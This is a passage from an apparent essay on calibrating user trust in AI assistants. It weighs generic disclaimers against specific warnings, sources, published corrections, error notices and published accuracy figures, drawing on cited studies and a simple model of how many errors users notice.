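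A general notice such as "this assistant can make mistakes" is equally true of every answer, so even an attentive reader can't use it to decide what to check. Assistant B, which was 80% sure of everything, had the same flaw. The notice may still inform a newcomer who didn't know that chatbots invent things. But by the winter of 2024–25, 82% of the German-speaking users surveyed by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* had heard of chatbots doing this.

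Repetition probably weakens such notices further, but the evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed people warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps over three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, but compliance fell much more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing. This supports the idea that people stop noticing a fixed line of text under every answer. It doesn't show that specific warnings stay effective longer, because the changing warnings differed only in appearance.

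No experiment seems to have followed users of an AI assistant for months and compared a standing disclaimer with warnings on particular answers. Users should keep heeding specific warnings for longer than a standing disclaimer if the warnings are rare and usually justified, because each one that proves right gives them a reason to heed the next. If an assistant hedged on half of its correct answers, users would learn to ignore its warnings.

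Specific warnings can also mislead people about whatever carries no warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people consider the other false headlines more accurate. Users of an assistant may similarly assume that unmarked answers have been verified. In the example above, that would be mostly harmless, since only ten of the 900 unmarked answers are wrong. It would be dangerous if the assistant had marked only five of the 50 errors instead of 40.

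### Design that restores feedback

Warnings are meant to make people doubt an answer before they know whether it is wrong. A developer can also make wrong answers easier to identify, which raises the share that people notice, *d*.

The best-tested way to help people judge an assistant's answers is to provide sources they can open. In an experiment with 308 people for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* suggests that links can also reassure people who never click on them. Sources therefore help most when users are still somewhat wary and check them.

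Visible corrections, like those in Wikipedia's edit history, take less effort. Freitag and colleagues (2023) found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that news corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. If readers trust a source too much, this loss of trust benefits them. It may also explain why a company would hesitate to publish corrections when its rivals don't.

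Notices about past errors would reach users who never recheck old answers. In the model of hidden errors, an assistant that is right 70% of the time appears right 98.5% of the time if users notice 5% of its errors. If the company later found 30% of the errors that users had missed and told the people affected, the share of errors users know about (*d*) would rise from 0.05 to about 0.34, and the assistant would appear right about 90% of the time. Users would still overestimate its accuracy, but by about 20 percentage points instead of 28.5.

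No experiment seems to have tested such notices with AI assistants. The survey by Ryser and colleagues hints at how people might react, because it included an example of an invented answer. One participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered about giving it up. Both had probably not known about the problem before. Most people reacted less strongly. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These shares may not hold for users in general, because participants were recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, and described their own trust from memory. The extreme reactions still suggest that a notice should explain which kind of question went wrong, or people may start to doubt reliable answers.

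Published error rates could provide that kind of detail. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people trusted a model more when told it was more accurate, but that this effect could change once they had seen the model perform. In the simulated navigation task, by contrast, drivers behaved much the same whether they believed their device was 75% or 95% reliable. Error rates may therefore matter most where people have little experience of their own, which is also where hidden errors do the most damage.

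Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but this duty does not cover ordinary chatbots. A single overall accuracy figure would not help a programmer who trusts an assistant's answers about medicines because the code it writes runs. A figure for medical questions might help, if the assistant showed it next to the answer and an independent tester had chosen questions like those people actually ask.
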